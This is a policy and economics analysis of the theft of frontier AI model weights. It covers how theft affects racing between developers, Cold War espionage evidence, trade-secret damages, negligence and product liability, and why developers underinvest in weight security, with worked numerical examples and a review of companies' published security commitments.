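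Finally, the thief gets weights, whereas Gan's developers publish what they have learned about building models. As Banerjee argued, a rival learns little from weights alone about how to train the next model. This weakens both arguments, because the thief gains less and the victim keeps its know-how. The exception is a model good enough to do AI research. In Gan's calibration, a model halfway through the takeoff period makes research about three times as fast as a model at the start of it, given the same computing power. A thief with a quarter as much computing power would move at half the speed.

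The thief may also fail to get the victim's safety research. Gan's calibration implies that each month of safety research makes later models about 8 percent less hazardous. A thief that jumps six months ahead without that research would face about 1.7 times the hazard at every later stage if it went at the same speed.

Gan notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals but leaves this out of the model. This is an important gap because the thieves most able to get past good security are those working for foreign states.

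### Rivals who can wait for each other

Being level has a different effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In the model, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, and both risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold. They race if the risk is low and keep pace with the threshold if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Both firms would then be better off keeping pace with the threshold, but each will race if it expects the other to.

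When the firms do pace, the one behind races until it catches up, while the leader may pause and wait. Once they are level, they advance together, provided they are not too far above the threshold. A theft that closes the gap could therefore make the pause happen sooner.

The effect of a theft also depends on the thief's abilities. In the middle range, the leader races because its rival might otherwise get ahead. If the rival could copy the leader's models but not improve them, the leader would control how fast both advanced, and it would pace itself rather than race because that is more profitable. A rival with a good laboratory could build on the copy and overtake the leader, so the leader would still have the same reason to race.

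Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that each firm keeps new models private for a fixed time. In the middle range, pacing then works only if that time is short, because a longer delay lets a firm race further ahead before its rival finds out and responds. A secret theft creates the same difficulty, since a firm that appears to be keeping to the safe pace may already have its rival's latest model.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. But their teams choose their level of safety only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so information lets them punish a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption better fits a race that lasts for years.

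### Could very strong security alarm rivals?

A government that relies on theft to keep up may see better security as a threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cyberattacks, or the threat of them, can stop a leader from rushing ahead and make a large advantage harder to achieve. Even operations less ambitious than stealing weights can erase much of an actor's lead. The paper also considers the possibility that AI helps developers reliably prevent such attacks. A rival would then lose a way to restrain the leader, and might race harder or turn to sabotage.

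Fudenberg and Koh mention a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues along these lines, in which the United States and China might sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Protecting weights would only partly weaken this threat. The measures that keep spies out of a network would also make it harder to sabotage through cyberattacks, but they wouldn't protect a data centre from a missile.

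A developer can also protect its weights without hiding what its models can do, for example by letting outside inspectors test the models and publish the results. That would give rivals the information that makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It would not reassure a government that objects to the leader's capabilities themselves, and such a government might take strong security as a sign that the leader means to keep them for itself. Nobody has tested how likely this reaction is, so any estimate is a judgement.

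### What spying did for East Germany

The best evidence on what a thief gains in a technological race comes from the Cold War. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, a draft paper by Glitz and Meyersson (2016), uses the records of the Stasi, East Germany's security service. Its informants in the West delivered 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information between 1968 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson matched each piece to an industry and compared productivity growth in East and West.

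Spying helped East Germany keep up with West Germany. An industry that received an unusually large amount of information (one standard deviation more) closed the gap with its West German counterpart by a further 6.6 percentage points over the next three years. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without spying, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, and a frontier model's weights would presumably be one of those. The benefit was greatest in industries that were already close to the Western frontier.

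This suggests that a state with a strong AI laboratory would gain most in the race from stealing a model, even if the theft added little to its ability to attack outsiders.

But the spying also crowded out East Germany's own research, according to the 2016 draft. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying that spying is "a way to keep up", not a way to become a world leader. The Diplomat (2017) notes that the Soviet Union often reached technical dead ends with what it had stolen. If AI follows the same pattern, a theft would cut the victim's lead without doing much to help the thief overtake. The comparison is imperfect, since the Soviet Union had trouble fitting stolen technology into its industries, whereas a stolen model works as soon as the thief has the machines to run it.

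The study is less informative about the second argument. Glitz and Meyersson found that the spying had no effect on productivity growth in West German industries, so theft did not visibly discourage the victims. However, East and West German firms competed for few of the same customers, and the victims lost little business. The result applies when a foreign state steals a company's model, but not when a direct competitor does.

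### When each effect is larger

A theft is most likely to speed up the race if it happens once, during the race, and the victim does not notice, because the victim's lead shrinks and nobody has a new reason to slow down. The effect is greater if the thief has its own laboratory and plenty of computing power, and if the stolen model is good at AI research. The effect is small if the thief can only run the model, or if open-weight models would have closed the gap within weeks anyway.

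The prospect of theft is most likely to slow the race if competing developers expect thieves to get every new model soon after it is finished and to take most of what the winner hoped to gain. The developers must all expect this before they decide how fast to go. A surprise theft does not meet this condition, but a widely known weakness in every developer's security could.

Present conditions partly test whether weak security discourages racing. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly had security no better than SL3 in December 2026, yet they are racing, so any deterrent effect is too weak to stop them. They might race even harder with better security, but if investors fear theft as little as their behaviour suggests, the difference is probably small.

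The answer could change if governments took over the race. A government that wants sole possession of a system would value it much more if nobody could steal it, and its rivals would fear losing much more. Moving from SL3 to SL4 mainly keeps out states, so it would both protect the leader's time for safety work and raise the value of winning. The protected time probably matters more while companies set the pace, but the higher value of winning could matter more if governments did, unless the leader also let its rivals see how capable its models were.

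## Can damages paid to the developer make good the harm to others?

A developer that can identify who stole its model can sue the thief, and a court may make him pay for everything the developer lost. The people he harmed with the model get none of that money. The prospect of damages may even leave them worse off, because a developer that expects to recover its losses has less reason to prevent a theft. They can sue the developer for guarding the weights carelessly, but that case is harder to win, and after a disaster the developer could pay only part of what it owed.

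### What the developer can claim

The U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings*, which Congress expanded through the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, allows "an owner" of a stolen trade secret to sue in federal court. In *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article for lawyers, Tishler (2026) argues that frontier model weights comfortably meet the legal definition of a trade secret. The table shows what a court can order. The amounts, in millions of dollars, come from the worked example, in which the developer loses 1,000 and the thief gains 600.

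| Remedy | What it depends on | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | An order to stop using or disclosing the secret | None |
| Actual loss | What the owner lost (L) | 1,000 |
| Unjust enrichment | What the thief gained (G), unless the award for actual loss already covers it | Up to 600 |
| Reasonable royalty, instead of damages for loss and enrichment | What a licence would have cost | Unclear, since the thief would have paid at most 600 and the developer would have wanted at least 1,000 |
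| Extra damages, if the theft was wilful and malicious | Up to twice the award | Up to 2,000 on top of an award for actual loss |

None of these amounts depends on H, so the developer receives the same award whether the theft costs outsiders $10 billion or nothing.

The law mentions outsiders only as people whom the developer's own remedy might hurt. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can send federal officers to seize stolen files without warning the suspect. The judge must first weigh the harm the seizure could do to third parties. Anyone harmed by a wrongful seizure can sue the developer that asked for it, but someone harmed because the thief kept the files has no such right.

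Seizure could still protect outsiders better than the other remedies. If an engineer leaves with the weights on a hard drive and keeps it at home, officers may seize the drive before he copies the files. But the developer must show that the suspect actually has the files and, as far as it reasonably can, where they are. It usually cannot do that when the thief is an unknown hacker abroad. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction without waiting for the developer, but an injunction compensates no one.

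### Who can collect from a thief

American courts can sometimes reach a foreign thief. The Act applies abroad if the offender is American or if someone did part of the theft in the United States. *Lost Profits and Unjust-Enrichment Damages for the Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (Franzoni and Kaushik 2024) describes Motorola's case against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Hytera had hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential documents with them. In 2020 a jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million, including $418.8 million in extra damages, one of the largest awards for stolen trade secrets. The average award in a sample of cases from 1950 to 2015 was about $3 million in federal courts and $13 million in state courts.

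Hytera sold its radios in the United States, so it had something to lose there. A foreign intelligence service sells nothing, and a gang may have spent the money or hidden it. Outsiders can sue a thief under ordinary law for the harm he did them, but they too may be unable to collect, and they have to share whatever he has with the developer. Suppose the thief has $600 million, and owes the developer $1,000 million and outsiders $300 million. If they share in proportion to what he owes them, outsiders receive about $138 million, compared with $300 million if the developer had no claim.

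Many outsiders would never sue. If a gang uses a stolen model to cheat two million people out of $500 each, the losses total $1 billion, but no victim has lost enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. Most would not know that a stolen model was involved.

The court also can't get the model back once people have copied it. An injunction against the thief does not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights from him. Under the Act, a later user is liable only if he knew or had reason to know that the secret was stolen. Tishler finds it unclear how this rule applies when the secret is contained in weights that anyone can download. Her example is a startup that builds on a public model and later learns that the model's maker had improperly copied a frontier model's abilities. Leaked weights would raise the same question.

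### Damages as a deterrent

Damages paid to the developer can also protect outsiders, because a thief who expects to pay them may decide not to steal, whoever receives the money. Suppose a competitor would gain $600 million from a theft but would certainly have to pay the developer $1,000 million. It would not steal the model, so outsiders would avoid the harm H, however large.

If the competitor has only a 50 percent chance of having to pay, it expects to lose $500 million and steals the model. Extra damages can raise the payment to $3 billion, and a chance above 20 percent is then enough to deter it.

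Damages deter theft only up to the sum at stake between the developer and the thief, which leaves out harm to others. A government that values a model at $5 billion would take it even if it were certain to pay $3 billion, but not if it also had to pay for $10 billion of harm to outsiders. A large award doesn't deter someone who owns very little, since he can't lose more than he has. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, so the threat of prison may deter him, but it doesn't deter a spy who never leaves his own country.

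Franzoni and Kaushik ask which measure of damages better deters a competitor from stealing technology: the owner's lost profits or the thief's gain (unjust enrichment). In their model, a rival can enter the owner's market by developing the technology itself, at a cost that only the rival knows, or by stealing it for nothing. Once the rival enters, both firms choose how much to sell, and the owner can't tell whether the rival stole the technology until trial.

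If a trial almost always catches the thief, stealing pays nothing whether damages depend on the thief's gain or on the owner's lost profits, so a rival's choice between stealing and honest development depends on how well honest development pays. When damages depend on the thief's gain, the owner expects to collect any profit that a dishonest rival makes, so it competes less hard. An honest rival then earns more, so more rivals choose to be honest. Suppose that development costs are spread evenly between zero and four times the monopoly profit. The formulas then imply that 79 percent of rivals steal if damages depend on the thief's gain, and 89 percent if they depend on lost profits. Both shares are high because few of these rivals could earn back the cost of honest development.

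If liability is unlikely, the firms hardly consider it when they decide how much to sell, so deterrence depends on the size of the award. In the economic model, the developer's lost profits are about 25 percent larger than the thief's gain, so awarding lost profits deters theft better, as long as the thief can pay. Liability for stealing model weights is probably more often unlikely than likely, because it is hard to identify the thief. But the economic model only covers rivals that sell in the same market, not spies or extortionists.

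The Hytera case also suggests that the prospect of damages can prolong the use of stolen secrets. Motorola began to suspect a leak in 2010 and sued in 2017. Hytera complained that Motorola had waited to profit from Hytera's sales. Whether or not that was true, a developer with a claim on the thief's profits has some reason to let him earn them. The Act limits the delay to three years after the owner discovers the theft, or should have discovered it. Waiting harmed nobody else in the radio case, but a thief with a frontier model could spend those three years breaking into companies.

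### Thefts that nobody reports

Thieves pay damages only if the developer sues, and firms often keep quiet. *Snatched Secrets* (Basu Choudhary and Searle, 2017) collects the reasons from earlier research. Some firms never notice the theft or can't find out who did it. Others are embarrassed, worry that a trial would reveal more of the secret, or don't want to upset a business partner. In one survey, 48 percent of respondents gave bad publicity as a reason for not reporting a computer breach to the police. One study found that a company's share price falls when it announces a theft of trade secrets, although research on other kinds of breach has found the effect to be small or brief.

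They also model a firm's decision whether to report a theft to the authorities. The firm has either high or low security. The authorities do not know which, and have to decide whether to give the case priority. The authorities can win a conviction only if the firm had high security, because a firm with low security has no legal right to the secret.

If an unreported theft stays secret, firms with low security never report one, because a report would bring them publicity but no conviction. Firms with high security always report, and the authorities give every case priority because every report comes from such a firm. If thefts become public anyway, both kinds of firm report. The authorities can no longer tell them apart, so they give cases priority only if enough firms have high security. That means at least half of them if neglecting a good case is as bad for the authorities as wasting effort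 on a hopeless one. Basu Choudhary and Searle worry that if too few firms have high security, firms could stop paying for it because nobody investigates, which would make investigation even less worthwhile.

They describe secrecy about unreported thefts as ideal from the authorities' point of view, but it is bad for outsiders. Nobody hears about thefts from the worst-protected firms, so hospitals and power companies don't know to hurry their repairs, and people harmed by a theft don't know there is a developer they could sue.

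### Security that the developer stops buying

A developer that expects the courts to help it needs less security, which is why Friedman, Landes and Posner thought trade-secret law was useful. If outsiders are also at risk, cutting that security leaves them less protected too.

In the worked example, the developer spends $139 million and the chance of theft is 0.10. Suppose it can recover half its loss from the thief, but this does not deter any thieves. A theft then costs the developer $500 million instead of $1,000 million, so the condition that sets its spending becomes 0.004 × 500 × e^(−0.01s) = 1. It spends 100 ln 2, or about $69 million, and the chance of theft rises to 0.20.

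Damages are a transfer, so they change the total social cost only by leading the developer to buy less security. If H is zero, the total falls from $159 million to $109 million, because security was mostly a waste. If H is $10 billion, the total rises from $1,159 million to $2,109 million.

Suppose instead that the developer recovers nothing, but the law halves the chance of theft at every level of spending. The condition is now 0.002 × 1,000 × e^(−0.01s) = 1, so spending again falls by $69 million. The chance of theft is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, the same as before the law, so outsiders are no safer. Society saves the $69 million, less the cost of enforcing the law.

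If the law does both, the developer spends nothing and the chance of theft is 0.20. In practice the developer would keep some protection, because it can sue only if it has taken reasonable measures.

The law's effect disappears completely because of the shape of the curve. Each extra million spent on security removes 1 percent of the remaining chance of theft. This saves the developer more than a million as long as that chance is above 0.10, so the developer always spends until the chance reaches 0.10, however much the law has already lowered it.

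The offset is only partial if p = a/(1 + ks). On this curve, the early millions remove a larger share of the remaining chance than the later ones. The developer's best spending is

s = (√(akL) − 1)/k

With a = 0.4 and k = 0.04, the developer spends $75 million, and the chance of theft is again 0.10. If the law halves a, the developer cuts spending to $46 million and the chance falls to 0.07. The chance would have fallen to 0.05 if spending had stayed at $75 million, so the cut in spending undoes about two fifths of the improvement.

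Security could also work best when it is nearly complete, a possibility Willemson raised in criticizing the 37 percent rule. The table includes a curve of this kind, on which spending $400 million would prevent all theft. Each cell gives the developer's spending in millions of dollars, followed by the chance of theft.

| Chance of theft if the developer spends s | No law | Law halves the chance of theft at every level of spending | Developer recovers half its loss |
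|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4e^(−0.01s) | 139, 0.10 | 69, 0.10 | 69, 0.20 |
| 0.4/(1 + 0.04s) | 75, 0.10 | 46, 0.07 | 46, 0.14 |
| 0.4(1 − s/400)² | 200, 0.10 | 0, 0.20 | 0, 0.40 |

On the last curve, a law that deters half of all thieves makes theft twice as likely, because the developer stops spending on security. A law that lets the developer recover money always reduces its spending by the same amount as a law that deters thieves, since the developer's choice depends only on the chance of theft multiplied by its own loss. But of the two, only deterring thieves can lower the chance of theft.

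These results are all theoretical. Basu Choudhary and Searle cite a model by Png and colleagues (2006) in which more prosecution of hackers similarly leads firms to protect themselves less, which increases the demand for prosecution. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for model weights or to know which of the three curves is most accurate.

### Suing the developer for carelessness

Outsiders might do better to sue the developer than the thief, because the developer is easier to find and usually has more money. If the developer had to pay for the harm a stolen model does, it would also have a reason to count H when it decides how much to spend on security.

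A 2024 article on Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even people with whom it has no contract. A frontier developer may therefore have to pay if someone suffers physical harm or property damage because it was negligent in developing a system, storing it (which includes guarding the weights) or releasing it.

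Suppose a gang steals a model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. To win a negligence case against the developer, the patient's family would have to establish that:

1. the developer owed the patient a duty of care;
2. it did not take reasonable care of the weights;
3. reasonable care would have prevented the theft;
4. the gang could not have shut down the hospital without the stolen model;
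5. the gang's own crimes do not relieve the developer of responsibility.

Judges have often been reluctant to blame one person for another's deliberate crime. But according to a 2024 RAND primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, summarized in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024), most American courts will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling a third party to cause foreseeable harm. The law varies between states. A developer would find it hard to claim that a theft was unforeseeable, since the industry has discussed the danger for years.

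It is probably harder to show that care would have made a difference. If the thief was a state, the developer can argue that even SL4 might not have stopped it. The family also has to show that the gang could not have attacked the hospital with a free open-weight model, because otherwise the stolen model did not cause the death. This roughly matches the definition of H, which counts only the harm that a theft adds, but one family would have great difficulty proving that the theft added to the harm from one attack.

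Much of H may not qualify for compensation. Negligence law mainly covers injury and property damage, and gives much less protection against purely financial losses, which are most of what fraud and extortion cause. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that courts extend developers' duties to some economic and emotional injuries, but only when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. That would help someone deceived by a model, but it is less clear that it would help someone harmed by a criminal using the model as a tool.

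### Is a stolen model a defective product?

In Europe, some victims may not have to prove carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account. The rules cover products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December by the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*).

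A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. If a thief takes a model before its release, the developer has not supplied it to anyone and is probably exempt. The exemption may not apply if the developer's staff already use the model for work in the EU, because the first commercial use there counts as putting it into service.

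The developer's liability is less clear if it has already released the model as a hosted service. The developer would argue that it supplied access to a model with safeguards, and that the copy which did the harm came from the thief. A company is also not liable for a defect that probably arose after it placed the product on the market, and the loss of refusal training could be such a defect. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially legally becomes its manufacturer.

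A victim could reply that the defect was the poor protection of the weights, which existed from the start and was always under the developer's control. If the court agreed, the thief's part in the harm would not reduce what the developer owed the victim. The argument is plausible, but a judge would have to accept that how a company stores its files is a feature of the product it sells. In American law too, Ramakrishnan lists the storage of weights among the matters that limit the scope of product liability.

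Even if the victim won that argument, the directive compensates only individuals. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. A patient could claim for an injury, but the hospital could not recover the ransom it paid.

American law could move in the same direction. According to Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies*, the proposed AI LEAD Act would apply the usual standards of product liability to AI developers in federal court. Victims could sue as a group, which would help people who have each lost too little to sue alone. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue. The bill would not settle whether a developer is responsible for a copy of its model that it never supplied.

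### What the developer can afford to pay

Liability gives a developer no reason to worry about harm beyond what it could pay. How much this weakens its incentive to take care depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it fell short of reasonable care.

Suppose a theft would cost outsiders $10 billion. Suppose also that a court always identifies the harm correctly and treats spending the social optimum of $371 million on security as reasonable care. The table shows what the developer in the worked example would spend on security, in millions of dollars, and the chance of theft. The amount it could pay in damages is whatever it has left after the theft.

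| Amount the developer could pay outsiders | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139, 0.10 | 139, 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 208, 0.05 | 208, 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 300, 0.02 | 371, 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 378, 0.01 | 371, 0.01 |

With $4 billion left, the developer spends more on security under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, spending $371 million on security frees it from paying outsiders anything, which is worth more to it than the extra security costs. The same is true whenever it could pay more than about $3.1 billion. A poorer developer would rather save the money and risk a judgment it can't pay in full.

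The advantage of negligence depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is, and judges have no agreed level of security for model weights. If they looked only at what other developers do, and every developer was at SL3, they would find SL3 reasonable and nobody would have to do more. Lawfare notes that statutes and industry standards can serve as evidence of what care requires, so mandatory standards would also affect these cases. Strict liability avoids the question of what care is reasonable. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes it for advanced AI, following the law on ultrahazardous activities such as blasting with explosives. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people, which are close to B in the formula.

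In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil sees two faults in current American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost. He wants strict liability and wider punitive damages. He admits these proposals are controversial, but says most objections concern whether AI could cause a catastrophe or whether politicians would accept them.

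Punitive damages could partly solve the problem of harm that is too large for the developer to pay for. In the earlier example, a theft has a 99 percent chance of costing outsiders $300 million and a 1 percent chance of costing them $1 trillion. A developer with $10.5 billion left could pay for the smaller harm but only about 1 percent of the larger one. Under strict liability without punitive damages, it would spend $172 million on security, compared with the social optimum of $374 million.

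A court could make up the difference by charging for the trillion-dollar risk in cases where no disaster happened. It would add about $10.1 billion to the $300 million in each case, since 99 such payments would cover one disaster. The developer would then spend $382 million on security, which is slightly too much because it still ignores what the thief and the public gain.

The extra payment would be about 34 times the actual harm, and a judge would have to justify it by pointing to a disaster that had not occurred. If the chance of that disaster is 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent, the payment should be only about $1 billion. Victims who won punitive damages would also receive far more than they had lost, while the victims of an actual disaster would still get about one cent for each dollar they lost. Under the EU directive, if the liable company is insolvent, member states may set up a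 scheme to compensate injured people, preferably without using public revenue.

Stronger liability may also make developers less willing to look for security weaknesses, just as Ramakrishnan expects it to discourage them from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. If a developer hires experts to attack its network and doesn't fix everything they find, victims of a later theft could use the findings as evidence against it. Not testing would leave them with less evidence. The developer might also be slower to admit to a theft, which would give outsiders less time to protect themselves.

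There is little evidence on how large any of these effects would be. It was still uncertain how well any of the legal measures worked, so Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts which ones looked most promising.

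## Is weight security a public good, and do developers supply too little of it?

Outsiders collect little after a theft, so their main protection is the security that the developer buys beforehand. That protection is a public good.

A gang that fails to steal a model cannot use it to attack anyone. The developer therefore could not protect only the hospitals that paid it, and protecting one hospital does not reduce the protection of others.

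The same security also protects the developer's sales. That benefit is private, because a competitor can gain those sales only by taking them from the developer. Security spending therefore provides both a private good and a public good.

Economists can call something a public good even if some people would rather not have it. A university laboratory that the developer refuses to deal with might prefer the weights to leak, but it gets the same secrecy as everyone else and cannot opt out.

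### Adding up what security is worth

Paul Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954) shows how much of a public good a society should buy. With an ordinary good such as bread, each person buys until another loaf is worth only its price to him. Everyone uses the same unit of a public good, so the value of one more unit is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Society should keep buying until that sum falls to the cost of the unit.

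Suppose another $1 million of security is worth $600,000 to the developer and one cent to each of 100 million other people. Its total value is $1.6 million, so it is worth buying, but the developer will not spend $1 million for a $600,000 benefit. The others will not contribute either because, as Samuelson pointed out, each person does best by understating how much they value it and leaving others to pay.

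In "Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods" (1984), Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler studied contributions to a public good that also bring the buyer a private benefit. That benefit leads people to buy even if they ignore everyone else, which can shrink the shortfall. In the worked example, the developer spends $139 million in its own interest and lowers the chance of theft from 40 to 10 percent. If a theft would cost outsiders $10 billion, their expected loss falls from $4 billion to $1 billion without their paying anything. Another $232 million would bring spending to the social optimum and cut their expected loss by a further $0.9 billion. The developer's self-interested spending therefore achieves more than three quarters of the reduction in outsiders' expected loss that the socially optimal budget would.

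The real share could be much lower, because a developer can choose security that mostly protects its sales. In the earlier example, the developer spent $99 million on security that stopped most criminals but hardly hindered a state.

### When the easiest target decides

Outsiders also depend on how well other developers protect similar models. Jack Hirshleifer's "From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot" (1983) illustrates this kind of problem with a round island where each resident builds the seawall along his own piece of coast. The sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest, so a resident gains nothing by building higher than his lowest neighbour. Hirshleifer found that people acting on their own undersupply such a good less than they do other public goods, because a resident who skimps floods himself too and his neighbours cannot make up for it.

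Hal Varian applied the idea to computers in "System Reliability and Free Riding" (2004). If a system is only as reliable as its least careful participant, the participant with the least to gain relative to their costs determines how reliable it is for everyone. Adding participants makes such a system less reliable.

Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights. The harm to outsiders is the same whichever model leaks, and a second leak adds no further harm. If thieves try all three and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27 percent. The table shows what happens as developers cut their own risk to 1 percent. The last column assumes a single thief who tries only the easiest target.

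| Developers that cut their risk to 1 percent | Chance of a leak if thieves try all three | Chance of a leak if one thief tries only the easiest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 10% |
| One | 20% | 10% |
| Two | 12% | 10% |
| All three | 3% | 1% |

If thieves attack every developer, each developer that improves its security helps outsiders. The first lowers the chance of a leak by 7.3 percentage points, the next by 8.0 and the last by 8.8, because extra protection is worth more when the other models are also safe. If a single thief picks the easiest target, improvements by the first two developers don't help outsiders until the third also improves. Real cases probably lie in between, because a gang will look for an easy target but several states may each want several models.

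Once one developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, other developers' secrecy no longer protects outsiders from misuse of that capability. In practice, the best open-weight models have arrived some months after closed models of similar capability, so secrecy still protects outsiders in the meantime.

### Why nobody wants to go first

The table also helps show what each developer gains for itself. A developer suffers some losses, such as embarrassment or the exposure of an unreleased product, only if its own model is stolen. Cutting its own risk by nine percentage points saves it an expected 9 percent of those losses, whatever other developers do. Other losses come from a thief selling a competing service, and these are just as large if the thief stole an equally capable model from another developer.

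Suppose that each developer would lose $1,000 million in this second way. Cutting its own risk is then worth $73 million to a developer if neither of the others has done so, $80 million if one has, and $88 million if both have. If the improvement costs $85 million, nobody will pay first, but each will pay if it is sure that both of the others will. If all three pay, each spends $85 million and saves $241 million. They can therefore be stuck with poor security that none of them wants, although mutual confidence would be enough for all three to improve it.

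If the improvement costs $150 million, all three developers would be better off if they all paid, but each would do better by not paying, even if it were confident that the others would. Outsiders who stand to lose $10 billion from a leak would gain about $2.4 billion if all three paid. That gain alone would justify spending up to about $800 million per developer.

AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that a company cannot simply prove how secure it is, even if it wants to. Its competitors will therefore reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Publishing full details of its defences would also help thieves.

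The cost of security also depends on competitors. A developer that delays a model by a month to secure it loses customers to companies that did not wait, but it loses much less if they all wait. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, calls this a race to the bottom. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he gives it as one of two reasons why companies buy less security than society needs. The other is that some of the harm falls on outsiders. His example is a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in wartime, which would not hurt the company's profits until war came.

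### How secure the leading developers are

Nobody publishes audited security levels, so the evidence consists mostly of informed guesses. In February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, put most leading developers between SL2 and SL3. He also expected that state hackers had already stolen weights from some company (Ladish 2024, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people preparing for SL5, estimated that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought that a few might have started on parts of SL4 and that some were much further behind (Thiergart 2025, *Security*).

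The Financial Times report of December 2026 fits this sequence, putting OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Free Press Journal (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that neither had fully reached SL3. On these estimates, the leading companies have risen at most about one level in almost three years. That somewhat understates their work, because each level is defined by the attackers a company can withstand, and attackers have improved.

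Anthropic's own account is consistent with the rating. Its main standard is ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which the company defined itself and which is separate from RAND's SL3. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers.

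The company also gave reasons to expect the problem to get harder:

- It rents computers from more and more providers, some with weaker security than others, so thieves have more places to attack.
- AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps the attackers.
- Checks on customers and defences against distillation make it harder to get what a thief wants through the ordinary service, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

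Safeguards meant to protect outsiders also increase the weight security that outsiders need, because a developer that tightens its filters without guarding the weights may push the most determined attackers towards theft.

A dispute over encryption in the same week is an example of outsiders having a stake in AI companies' security. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that discoveries by leading AI companies threatened widely used encryption, although Daily Sabah notes that officials did not consider the risk immediate. According to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, the agency feared that an adversary who stole the discoveries, or made them independently, could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. Free Press Journal adds that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. The senders may never have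 used an AI model, and they have no say in how an AI company guards its work.

### What developers have promised

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties protections to how dangerous its models are. It later set ASL-3 as the standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. According to its list of revisions, Anthropic changed a footnote on 14 May 2025. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

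Anthropic began applying ASL-3 that same month. AI Lab Watch suspects that the company changed the footnote because it could not have met the standard under the old wording. The change matters whatever the motive. The 2025 policy counted anyone who could request access to systems that process the weights as such an insider, which probably covers many employees. An outside hacker who takes over one of their accounts gains the same access, so weak protection against insiders also weakens protection against outsiders.

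The 2025 policy also promised a future standard, ASL-4, that would protect weights from states. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety goals and regular risk reports. It said it did so partly because a single company might be unable to meet the higher standards, and it cited RAND's view that stopping the most capable states would take help from national security agencies. It also argued that the earlier policy had worked in some respects, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months.

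Anthropic's new goals include achieving a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but it keeps most of the list private. In the same document, Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could fully automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. If that happens, the company would hold its most valuable weights yet before the improvements are due.

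OpenAI and Google DeepMind committed to less in their 2025 policies. AI Lab Watch judged OpenAI's "High" security standard vague and roughly equal to SL2, and OpenAI left its "Critical" standard for later. DeepMind recommended SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model could do, and reserved SL4 for models that could do AI research almost without people. Nevo notes that DeepMind recommended only SL2, which is not meant to stop a criminal syndicate, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

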